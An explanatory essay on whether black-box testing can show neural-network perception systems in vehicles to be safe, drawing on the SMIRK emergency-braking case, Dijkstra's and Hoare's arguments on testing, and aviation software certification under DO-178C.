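# Whether black-box testing can establish the safety of neural-network perception systems

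## Perception networks, black-box tests and what "safe" can mean

A perception network is a neural network trained to turn sensor data, mostly camera images, into descriptions of the surroundings, such as the label "pedestrian", a box marking where the pedestrian appears in the image, or a position or distance. Driverless taxis and cars with automatic emergency braking depend on these networks. Their makers check them largely from the outside, by feeding in images and comparing the outputs with the right answers. Engineers and computer scientists disagree about whether such tests can ever show that a network is safe.

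A concrete example is SMIRK, a small and unusually well-documented emergency-braking system that Swedish researchers and engineering firms built to run in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its design, data and test results. SMIRK has to brake if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian. A radar tracks objects on the road ahead. When the software calculates that the car will reach an object in less than four seconds, it passes the latest camera image (752 by 480 pixels) to a perception network, which has to determine whether the object is a person.

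### What the network computes

An image enters the network as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The numbers go through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum. In the most common design, it passes on zero instead if the sum is negative.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, two middle layers of three neurons each, and two possible labels. Each neuron in the middle layers computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 0 if the sum is negative. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1. The first neuron has the weights 4 and 1, so it computes 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The second has the weights 0 and −2, so its sum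 is −2 and its output is 0. The third outputs 1. The next layer applies its own weights to these outputs (1, 0, 1) and gets 3, −2 and 8, which become 3, 0 and 8. The output layer then computes one weighted sum per label, and the label with the larger sum is the network's answer.

SMIRK's detector does the same kind of arithmetic with 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights. It uses YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf design that outputs boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. SMIRK treats a box as a pedestrian when the score is above 0.448, a threshold the developers chose to keep false alarms rare.

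The weights come from training. A program runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the resulting boxes and scores are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. SMIRK's developers went through their training images ten times in this way. After that the weights stay fixed. At no point does anyone write a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) consider this the main difference from ordinary software, whose rules programmers write as code. They argue that when a program learns its rules from examples, a description of what the system should do must also cover the examples and the training.

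### Network errors and accidents

A perception network is part of a larger system that includes other sensors, a planner that decides what the vehicle should do, and brakes and steering that carry out the plan. The network can therefore make an error without an accident happening, and vice versa.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, call any image for which the network's output is wrong a misperception. Overlooking a nearby vehicle may cause a crash, while overlooking a distant one probably has no effect. The danger also depends on how long the error lasts. A car waiting to turn left across traffic is in danger when its network overlooks an oncoming vehicle for enough consecutive frames that the planner starts the turn. Salay and colleagues therefore define a hazardous misperception as a driving situation paired with a pattern of errors that leads to a crash in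 that situation. One such pattern might be missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames.

SMIRK's results contain both kinds of mismatch. In 25 simulated encounters, the system detected the pedestrian in the first possible frame every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, so braking barely reduced the car's speed. In the other, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away. The testers also counted a box as wrong if it overlapped too little with the true one, but some of these boxes surrounded real pedestrians, and braking for them would have been correct.

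The rest of the system can also make an error more or less dangerous. SMIRK has a second network that compares each image with the training images and rejects those that look too different, to stop the car from braking for a traffic cone. On the final test images within 50 metres, this check cut false detections from 178 to 21 but raised missed pedestrians from 165 to 2,927. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do very little about sudden braking for no reason. Whether the trade-off is good therefore depends on the driver, and the answer might well be different in a car without one.

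Robotaxis have had accidents even when their sensors detected the obstacle. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. Its sensors detected both halves of the bus, but the tracking software kept the front half and discarded the rear, and the taxi drove into the back of the bus.

Ordinary accuracy scores do not capture any of this, because they give every error the same weight. *EPSM* (2025) notes that a perception system can do very well on the usual measures and still make the misdetections that lead to severe accidents. It proposes a safety-weighted score and tests it on a dataset of simulated crashes. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a further limitation of testing on recorded images. On the road, the planner can make up for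 an error by revising its plan, but these tests include no planner, so they do not show which errors would have mattered.

A performance figure for a network does not translate directly into a safety figure for a vehicle. Salay and colleagues quote two sample claims from an earlier safety template. The first is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The second is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The template left out the reasoning needed to get from the first claim to the second.

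### The vocabulary of testing

Black-box testing means feeding a system inputs and checking its outputs without looking at how it works inside. For a pedestrian detector, the tester submits pictures and records the boxes the detector returns. White-box testing uses knowledge of the code, or of the network's weights and internal activity. A white-box tester could, for instance, use the weights to calculate which pixel changes would lower the "pedestrian" score fastest. Black-box testing is attractive because it needs no model of the internals and so scales to large, complex systems, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. All the SMIRK results above come from checking outputs.

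Checking an output requires a test oracle, something that decides whether the output is right. For photographs of real streets, the oracle is usually a person who has drawn a box around each pedestrian. SMIRK's team had an easier task because the simulator provides the figure's position to the pixel, but even this oracle was sometimes doubtful. In one image the "true" box was much too tall, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian showed below the visible arm, and the detector's more sensible box counted as an error. Where nobody has labelled the images, testers can compare the network's outputs with each other instead. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes an oracle that takes an image the network classifies correctly, alters it slightly, and reports a fault if the network's label changes.

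The oracle in turn depends on a specification, a statement of what the system must do, precise enough to check an output against. SMIRK has one for the whole system (brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent) and several for the network. For example, the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and must place each one within 50 centimetres of the actual position. None of these requirements defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Salay and colleagues point out that perception tasks are hard to specify, which is a major reason engineers use machine learning for them.

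The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, mentions weather, geography, time of day and road features. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright rather than lying on the road. A human driver is responsible for keeping a vehicle within such limits. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless vehicle must do this itself, including when conditions change mid-journey.

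Two systems with the same domain can face very different mixtures of inputs. A system's operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. SMIRK's test images do not follow an operational profile. The team generated them on a regular grid of walking speeds, angles and distances to cover the domain evenly, and 97% of the final test images contain a pedestrian. On a real country road, nearly every image would contain no pedestrian. The share of errors on the grid is informative about the detector, but it does not by itself show how many errors to expect per hour of driving.

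A held-out test set is a set of labelled examples that the developers keep out of training and model selection, so that the network cannot score well merely by fitting them. SMIRK's team divided its simulated people by appearance. The training images showed three adult figures, and the final test used a businesswoman, a construction worker and a child. Engineers who had taken no part in development ran the test. Of the 4,255 pedestrians that the detector missed at any distance, 4,126 were images of the child, nearly all of them more than 80 metres away and so outside the design domain.

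### Four meanings of "safe"

With these terms in place, the sentence "the system is safe" can make at least four different claims:

- (a) the system makes no dangerous error on any input;
- (b) its failure rate is below a stated bound, at a stated confidence level;
- (c) it has fewer accidents than human drivers;
- (d) no attacker can bring about a failure.

Claim (a) is the field's oldest ideal. Berthier and colleagues write that for systems whose failure can kill, one would like absolute certainty that the system meets its specification. They add that tests cannot cover every possibility in any practical case, but industry relies on them anyway. A single dangerous input refutes (a), but someone must first define which errors are dangerous. SMIRK's detector missed a pedestrian within 50 metres in 165 of 92,592 images, but the camera delivers ten images a second, so one missed frame may do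 no harm.

Claim (b) allows for failures and limits how often they happen. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per input, hour or mile under a given operational profile, so the claim has no definite meaning without a stated profile. The confidence level describes the statistical method. At 95%, the method would give a true bound in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole test. Testers use different methods for (a) and (b). *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) distinguishes falsification, the search for any input that makes the system fail, from estimating how probable failure is. Finding a failure disproves (a) but does not by itself settle (b), and a search that finds none proves neither claim.

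Claim (c) concerns whole vehicles, since a network on its own has no accident record. Koopman and Widen say it is the main criterion in the safety messages of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise. They consider it inadequate alone, partly because a fair human baseline is hard to construct and a good average can hide a specific fault. In one of their cases, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. A low overall crash rate would not make that behaviour acceptable. The US road-safety regulator has historically looked for patterns of specific faults like this rather than comparing a vehicle's total risk with that of human drivers.

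Claim (d) does not depend on how likely an input is to occur by chance. Huang and colleagues review the evidence on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong. An input that would almost never occur by accident hardly affects (b), but an attacker can produce it at will. SMIRK's developers make no claim of type (d) because the automotive standard they followed, ISO 21448, does not cover deliberate attacks.

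The official definitions do not settle which claim is meant. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in cars, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where "unreasonable" means unacceptable by society's moral standards. New international rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, combine that definition with a version of (c). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This is a stricter comparison than the average of all drivers, which includes tired and drunk ones. The rules are not yet final everywhere, because a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gave the countries that are party to its vehicle agreement six months to object to the draft regulation.

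Much of the dispute over testing comes from confusing these claims with one another. A researcher who fools a detector with a doctored picture has refuted (d), and perhaps (a), but may present the result as if it refuted (b). A company with a good accident record has evidence for (c), which its customers may mistake for evidence for (a). Even if (a) held perfectly for a network, the car using it could still brake too late, as SMIRK did twice.

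There are four positions on what testing can do. Some researchers hold that it cannot establish safety, because the possible images vastly outnumber any set of tests and good results on some images guarantee nothing about the rest. Others reply that regulators already certify aircraft and railway software without trying every input and mostly without formal proof, so perception networks should not have to meet a standard that other systems don't meet. Advocates of formal verification want a mathematical proof that the network satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set. Many safety engineers would combine test results with limits on where and how the system operates, independent backups, and monitoring in use, and judge the evidence as a whole.

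## The case that testing cannot establish safety

The argument that tests cannot show a system to be safe is older than perception networks. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1969), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, described a computer at his university that could, according to its documentation, multiply any two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such pairs, and at tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A black-box tester can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

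The multiplier would perform only a tiny fraction of the 2^54 possible multiplications in its working life. Dijkstra still wanted all of them to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones a program will need.

Engineers who work on driverless cars have applied this reasoning to camera images. Put together from their writings, the argument runs as follows:

1. A perception network can receive far more different images than anyone could test.
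2. A black-box test shows how the network behaves on the images tried.
3. To conclude anything about an untried image, a tester needs a reason to expect the network to handle it as well as the tried ones. With ordinary software, the reason comes from the code and the specification.
4. A trained network has no code that people can read in this way, and nobody can specify its task in terms of pixels.
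5. Black-box tests therefore cannot show that the network is free of dangerous errors.

Many practitioners recognise the difficulty. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reviewed research on checking safety-critical machine learning and surveyed 49 practitioners, mostly from the car and aerospace industries. Twenty-nine said their organisations found such checks particularly hard, and only ten thought their organisations well prepared. Respondents who worried about the number of possible inputs also tended to worry about the opacity of networks (the rank correlation was 0.91), so they may well see these as a single problem. Yet respondents still saw value in testing, and the remedy they found most promising was simulated test cases.

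Several recent publications restate the argument. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and co-author of the robotaxi paper discussed above, called it "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety" in a conference talk reported by James (2026) in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*. He also said that many AI developers do not know what safety engineering involves. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers trust critical systems because they understand almost completely how those systems work, and that such understanding is infeasible for learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the milder claim that generating tests gives little assurance without an argument that the tests are adequate.

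### How many images there are

Many image classifiers take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. With 256 possible levels for each number, there are 256^150,528 possible images, or about 10^362,508. A computer testing a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^26 by now. SMIRK's camera produces larger images, and there are about 10^2,607,835 possible images of that size.

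Nearly all of these images are coloured noise that no camera on a road would ever record. A fairer count would include only realistic scenes. Their number is unknown, but there are still far too many to test them all. If each colour value in one ordinary photograph of 224 by 224 pixels either stays the same or changes by a single level, which no human viewer would notice, there are 2^150,528 possible images, or about 10^45,313. *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* (Pei, Wang and colleagues) gives the corresponding figure for a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit as up to 2^784, or about 10^236.

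The number of possible digital images is finite, although Fraunhofer ESK's *Artificial intelligence cannot be validated with conventional methods* describes the possible inputs as infinite. A finite set of inputs is sometimes small enough to test in full. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a network whose inputs all lie on a fixed grid, with a table that gives the correct decision at every grid point. The developers run the network on the entire grid, compare each output with the table, and store a correction wherever the two differ. Because this covers every valid input, black-box testing establishes that the outputs are correct once the corrections are applied. A network that processes camera images has far too many possible inputs to test this way, and there is no table of correct answers for them.

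### How many networks there are

A medium-sized network has about 25 million weights. If each is a 32-bit number, together they form a string of 800 million bits, and there are 2^800,000,000 such strings, or about 10^240,824,000. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) similarly observe in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that there are too many functions that could assign a label to every pixel of an image for anyone to comprehend or analyse exhaustively.

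But a tester only has to examine the trained network that goes into the car, not every possible set of weights. A 100-megabyte program file also has 2^800,000,000 possible contents, and nobody regards this as an obstacle to testing the program.

The number of weights also prevents people from reading the network's logic. The car standard ISO 26262 requires engineers to review source code and to measure structural coverage, usually the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. Borg and colleagues say that such techniques do not apply to a network with hundreds of millions of weights. Pei and colleagues point out that a single image makes a network run all of its statements, so coverage reaches 100% after one test and means nothing. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), a study from the car supplier Bosch, Willers, Sudholt and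 colleagues say that opacity also hampers fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to the component faults that could have caused it.

Testers also cannot check a network piece by piece. A programmer can test in isolation a routine that computes stopping distances, because it has a defined job and its results are right or wrong. A single neuron in SMIRK's detector outputs a number, but no requirement specifies what that number should be.

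Old test results lose much of their value when developers retrain the network. If a programmer changes one routine in a well-structured program, colleagues can often show from the code that the other routines do not depend on it, so earlier tests of those routines still count. Retraining a network can change every weight at once, so for testing purposes the result is a new network. Developers retrain repeatedly in practice. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee, notes that a system on public roads will meet new kinds of vehicle, and that its developers must then collect images of them and retrain. Developers can easily run the stored test images through each new version, but evidence from millions of miles of driving is much harder to renew.

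### From a tested input to its neighbours

Many ordinary computing systems have too many possible inputs to test them all. There are 2^128 possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a machine that performed a billion additions a second would need about 10^22 years to add them all. If untested inputs were enough to make a system untrustworthy, nobody could trust a computer to add. The number of possible inputs is therefore not enough to show that testing cannot establish a network's safety. The argument also depends on the claim that networks differ from adders in some relevant way.

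In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra explained that engineers study an adder's internal structure, rather than treating it as a black box, until they are convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". This reasoning replaces most of the tests.

SMIRK's rule of consulting the network when an object is less than four seconds away is a simple example. It could be a single line of code that divides distance by speed and compares the result with 4. A tester who reads that line sees one branch with one boundary. An object 20 metres away, approached at 10 metres per second, takes the same path through the code as an object 20.1 metres away, and the specification requires the same response to both. One test can therefore stand for a large class of inputs. A few more tests should go close to the boundary, say at 3.9 and 4.1 seconds. Because the line divides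 by speed, the tester will also try a speed of zero, which a random sample might never include.

Networks also have something like branches. In the small network worked through earlier, the second neuron outputs 0 for the inputs 0 and 1, and continues to output 0 until the second input drops below zero. As long as no neuron switches between off (outputting 0) and on, each output of the network is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Six such neurons allow at most 2^6 = 64 combinations of on and off, few enough for an analyst to go through one by one, while a million neurons allow up to 2^1,000,000.

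Even a complete list of these combinations would not help much, because they correspond to nothing that people recognise. Willers and colleagues write that networks divide the input space into regions that are largely impossible to interpret. In the braking rule, by contrast, the two sides of the branch mean "less than four seconds away" and "at least four seconds away", and the specification defines what to do in each case. A tester who knows that two street scenes activate the same neurons still does not know whether they should get the same label.

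The belief that a network will treat similar images alike is an assumption. The National Academies write that safety depends on a kind of smoothness, where an input between training examples gets an answer between theirs, and that some learning methods have inherent difficulty with this. Adversarial examples show that the assumption can fail even for images that look identical to people.

Testers can sometimes replace the assumption with a check. VeriVis, a tool built by Pei and colleagues, works entirely from outside the network and can try every distinct image produced by rotating a given photograph by up to five degrees. There are only finitely many such images, because pixels have whole-number values and positions. The check shows whether the network fails on any of those rotations, but it must be repeated for each new photograph.

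### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels

The tester's reasoning in the braking example relied partly on the specification, which requires the same response at 20 metres and 20.1 metres. To reason the same way about a pedestrian detector, the tester would need a rule specifying which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian.

A rule that defines a pedestrian by pixel values might require a shape that is taller than it is wide, with a skin-coloured patch near the top. It would miss a person in a hooded coat seen from behind and accept a shop-window mannequin. More clauses could fix these cases, but other streets would present new exceptions. No number of clauses could separate two scenes that produce the same image. Because a camera records only the light that reaches it, a woman waiting at a bus stop and a life-size photograph of her on the shelter wall can produce exactly the same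 pixel values. A rule that refers only to pixels must give both the same label, so it will mislabel one of them.

Specialists agree that nobody can write such a rule. Willers and colleagues say that nobody can specify a pedestrian "in all varieties" well enough for a rule-based program to recognise one every time. Pei and colleagues compare a full specification of a network's task to a specification of the human brain. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Koopman says the central difficulty of machine learning is that "you don't know how to write the requirements".

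Some specifications, including several of SMIRK's, are written in ordinary words. Abrecht and colleagues recommend describing the operational design domain at this level, in terms of weather, road features and types of road user, and using varied recordings from real roads to capture the finer detail. Even these descriptions go out of date. When electric scooters appeared, many datasets had no category for their riders. A detector trained on such data would generally classify them as pedestrians, and someone has to decide whether that counts as an error.

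A person can label any single image, but without a rule stated in terms of pixels, a tester cannot sort the untested images into classes that one test could represent. Developers have to rely on examples instead. The National Academies say that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, whereas a conventional component has a written specification. They consider the learned component's specification permanently incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

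A set of examples also fits more than one rule. In IEEE Spectrum, Koopman gives the example of a car that learns to avoid pedestrians by training on volunteers who all wear orange safety shirts. It may learn to recognise arms and legs or orange shirts, and tests with the same volunteers would not reveal which. Such errors have occurred in practice. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated background snow as evidence of a bear. According to IEEE Spectrum, a network at Google recognised dumbbells only when an arm was attached.

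This makes it hard to choose a small set of tests well. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) accept that no dataset can cover every real situation and propose a limited set of test data that still covers the critical inputs. But Willers and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify the critical inputs beforehand. People judge how difficult a scene is by its objects, lighting and behaviour, whereas a network picks up correlations between pixel values, so a scene that looks easy to a person may be hard for the network.

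*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves, under an assumption from cryptography, that a network can carry a hidden fault that no efficient black-box test will find, though the proof does not show that ordinary training produces such faults. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs on a test set that may have been part of its training data. Accurate evaluation is then possible only if nearly all the inputs come from a small set, because otherwise the model could have memorised the test answers while failing elsewhere. Street scenes do not come from a small set, so a test of a perception network means little unless the developers have held the test images back. Willers and colleagues warn that developers often do not. Good labelled images are expensive, and developers tend to keep training until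 the network reaches its targets on the test set.

### Which kinds of safety the argument concerns

The argument is sound for networks that read camera images if "safe" means claim (a), that the system makes no dangerous error on any input. Almost all possible images remain untested, and the tester has no readable code or specification that would extend the results to them. The argument also holds for claim (d), that no attacker can cause a failure, because an attacker can search the untested images for one that does.

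The counting argument does not affect claim (b), a bound on the failure rate. A failure rate is an average over the inputs that occur in use, and a random sample can estimate an average without any reasoning from one image to its neighbours. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider testing insufficient for the most critical systems, but because demonstrating a very low failure rate would take an enormous length of failure-free operation, not because of the number of possible images. Koopman himself suggested in IEEE Spectrum that a company whose software had driven 10 billion simulated miles without trouble could argue that the situations it had not met must be rare. The counting argument also does not affect claim (c), which compares a vehicle's accidents with those of human drivers.

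Car designers do not need (a) in the way Dijkstra needed it for the multiplier. Programmers build on a product without checking it, so a single wrong one can spoil everything computed from it. Car designers can plan for errors in their perception network, for example by combining several frames or adding a radar. The car industry's definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, is also weaker than (a). Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, considers that definition too lax because in his view it means only that a car is not dangerous enough to recall. But even the safety case he describes, a written argument backed by evidence, has to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, which does not require it to be right about every possible image.

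## The case that safety-critical software is already certified by testing

Regulators do not require ordinary software to be right about every possible input. The programs that move an airliner's control surfaces, keep trains apart and shut down nuclear reactors have far more possible inputs than anyone could test, and engineers have formally proved only a small part of this software correct. Regulators still approve it, and it has killed very few people. Defenders of testing conclude that a perception network should face the same standard as an autopilot, because keeping the network off the road over untested inputs would also justify grounding every modern airliner.

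Rushby observes in *Explaining Software Certification* that certification seems to work for passenger aircraft, trains and nuclear power, where software has caused no major calamity. He is less confident about medical devices.

### Why software became reliable without proof

The classic version of the argument comes from Tony Hoare, a computer scientist who spent much of his career on methods for proving programs correct. Around 1970 he thought it was easy to show that exhaustive testing, and even testing by sampling, was futile (quoted in a mailing-list post by Martyn, 2020). By the 1990s he had changed his mind, and in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) he asked why twenty years of warnings about unreliable software had not come true.

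Hoare's main evidence was a count of deaths by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had reliably attributed several thousand to dependence on computers, but only ten or so of those to software errors. Most of those ten came from wrong dose calculations in radiation treatment for cancer. Hoare also pointed to telephone exchanges, which ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code while engineers made thousands of updates a year.

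Hoare's count was probably too low. Embedded Artistry's list of *historical software accidents and errors* includes 28 US soldiers who died at Dhahran in 1991, after an accumulating clock error caused a Patriot battery to miss an incoming missile. A Gresham College (2018) lecture on computer-related harm to patients argued that hospitals under-report preventable deaths and injuries and that nobody knows their true number. But even several times his figure would be a small share of several thousand deaths.

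Hoare's explanation came from factory quality control. When a product fails a test, a good manufacturer repairs it and also re-examines the whole production line until the cause is found, so the test checks the production methods more than the product. He thought the same was true of programs. If a team plans severe tests before writing any code, and the program passes them all the first time, it would be very surprising if the team's methods were seriously flawed. In *Retrospective* (2009), Hoare wrote that tests "test the programmer, not the program", and soon persuade error-prone programmers, among whom he counted himself, to leave the profession.

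This answers Dijkstra's objection that tests cover only the inputs tried. A tester can use the passed tests to judge the quality of the methods, and use that judgment to predict how the software will behave on untried inputs. As Hoare noted, tests planned before the code exists are also necessarily black-box, since there is no code to inspect yet.

He also explained why fixing each bug as it turns up works so well. He compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites immediately and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. Early tests and the first customers expose the vicious bugs, because people use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways. The remaining bugs are numerous but rarely matter. In a mature system, a typical newly found error might occur only once in 5,000 years. If users report a hundred new errors like this each year, the program must contain roughly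 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 of them. Fixing every reported error for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them.

Hoare called this division a conjecture and asked researchers to check it. Even if it is right, the half a million gentle bugs together cause about a hundred failures a year. That is tolerable in a telephone exchange, where a failure may drop one call. He warned that some of the telephone engineers' remedies, such as resetting suspicious records and losing a little data, would be unsuitable for air traffic control. He also gave much of the credit for software's reliability to design reviews, spare capacity and well-structured programming languages, so his paper does not support relying on testing alone.

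For a perception network, the production line is the collection of images and the training. Tests can expose faults there, such as the lack of children in SMIRK's training images, and a developer who adds them is correcting the method, as Hoare recommended. It is harder to infer from good methods that the network will work on untested inputs. Hoare trusted that inference for conventional software because experienced people had written the code and could give their colleagues reasons why it worked, but nobody can give such reasons for 7.5 million trained weights.

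### How regulators approve aircraft software

Aviation has the most fully documented procedure. Manufacturers normally follow the DO-178B guidelines from 1992 or their 2012 successor, DO-178C. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that safety engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if a given function failed or did something unintended. The answer determines the software's level, from A to E, and the level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. An objective might be to review the requirements, or to show which requirement each piece of code serves. At the higher levels, people outside the development team must carry out some of the checks.

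| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated failures per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor: annoyance to the crew | 10⁻³ | 28 | 26 |
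| E | None | no limit | none | none |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because many hazards come from interactions between parts that work well on their own.

Developers derive their tests from the requirements. If a pump is required to start when a tank falls below a certain level, the tester sets the level above and below that value and checks whether the pump starts. So far this is black-box testing, but a tool also records which parts of the code run during the tests. If no test reaches a piece of code, then a test is missing, the requirements are incomplete, or the code has no purpose and should be removed.

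Level A requires the strictest measure of structural coverage, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001), a guide by specialists from NASA, the FAA and industry, explains why regulators rely on such measures. It argues that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not apply to software, and that drawing conclusions from anything less than a test of every input is dangerous. Coverage at least gives some indication of how complete the tests are.

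MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a car brakes only if three conditions all hold, roughly as in SMIRK: the radar reports an object less than four seconds away (A), the detector reports a pedestrian (B), and a second check accepts the image as normal (C). There are 2³ = 8 combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough to satisfy MC/DC.

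| Test | A | B | C | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | brake |
| 2 | false | true | true | do not brake |
| 3 | true | false | true | do not brake |
| 4 | true | true | false | do not brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A alone can affect it. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 for C. With ten conditions joined in this way, there are 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC needs only 11 tests.

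Suppose a programmer mistakenly makes the car brake when A holds together with either B or C. Tests 1 and 2 cover both outcomes of the decision, braking and not braking, which satisfies a weaker measure called decision coverage. The faulty program passes both tests, but in test 3 it brakes when it should not, which reveals the mistake.

Testing is only one part of certification. In the presentation *DO-178C*, Cofer (2012), an engineer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, sums up verification as review, analysis and test. He describes DO-178B as mainly about quality rather than safety, meant to show that the software does what its requirements specify and nothing else.

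### The accident record

Rushby reported in 2011 that investigators had never attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. Software had also prevented many crashes. Accidents in which disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground or a mountain caused half of all aviation deaths until a software-based warning system largely eliminated them.

There had been less serious failures, including one accident with serious injuries. In one case in 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London, and the crew found some tanks critically low on fuel. Rushby explains how this happened despite sixfold redundancy. Two main computers controlled the fuel, and the system gave control to whichever seemed healthier. Both had reported faults, and the system chose the one that could no longer send commands. The backups stayed off because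 the two main computers had not both reported complete failure. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam.

According to Rushby, essentially all known failures of flight software came from wrong or incomplete requirements, and none from programming errors. The Boeing 737 MAX fits this description, with far worse consequences. Two of these aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby class this as a system failure, in which the parts work as their requirements specify but the requirements may be faulty.

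The 2011 finding still holds for the 737 MAX if "software error" means code that departs from its requirements. Passengers would probably use a broader definition, under which the software was a cause of both crashes because it moved the aircraft into a dive. The record therefore shows that DO-178 is very good at getting code to match its requirements, but it is much weaker evidence that the requirements are right. This is a problem for extending DO-178 to perception, because nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a pedestrian detector must do.

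Rushby also doubts that the guidelines alone explain aviation's safety record, because investigators study every accident, a few experienced companies do most of the work, and new generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years. He concludes that the procedure seems to work well, but "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". Driverless-car developers retrain their networks far more often than Boeing or Airbus designs a new aircraft, so they may not have the benefit of that slow pace.

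### Applying the aviation rules to a network

In the braking example, a wrong "or" changes the structure of the code, and tests chosen to cover that structure can find the error. A network's faults lie in its weights, and it runs nearly the same instructions for every image whatever those weights are. A single image could therefore achieve 100% code coverage on a well-trained network that finds almost every pedestrian, and also on one with random weights that finds none.

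A tester could instead count every neuron as a separate decision. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) explains that what MC/DC would then require depends on how the neurons treat their sums. If they use a smooth curve, full coverage is trivial because there are no branches to cover. If they set negative sums to zero, as in the examples above, full coverage is out of reach. Researchers have since proposed coverage measures designed for networks.

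Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examined which DO-178C objectives a neural network could meet. They assumed that training finishes before the aircraft flies and that the weights then stay fixed. In their scheme, the trained network serves as the detailed requirements, and engineers write code that carries out its arithmetic.

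Engineers cannot trace individual weights to the functions they serve or show that the tests cover all the behaviour the weights encode. Storing the weights in a separate data file, as DO-178C allows for settings, would not solve this, because developers must still verify all the behaviour that results from the file. That is practical for a small table but not for millions of weights.

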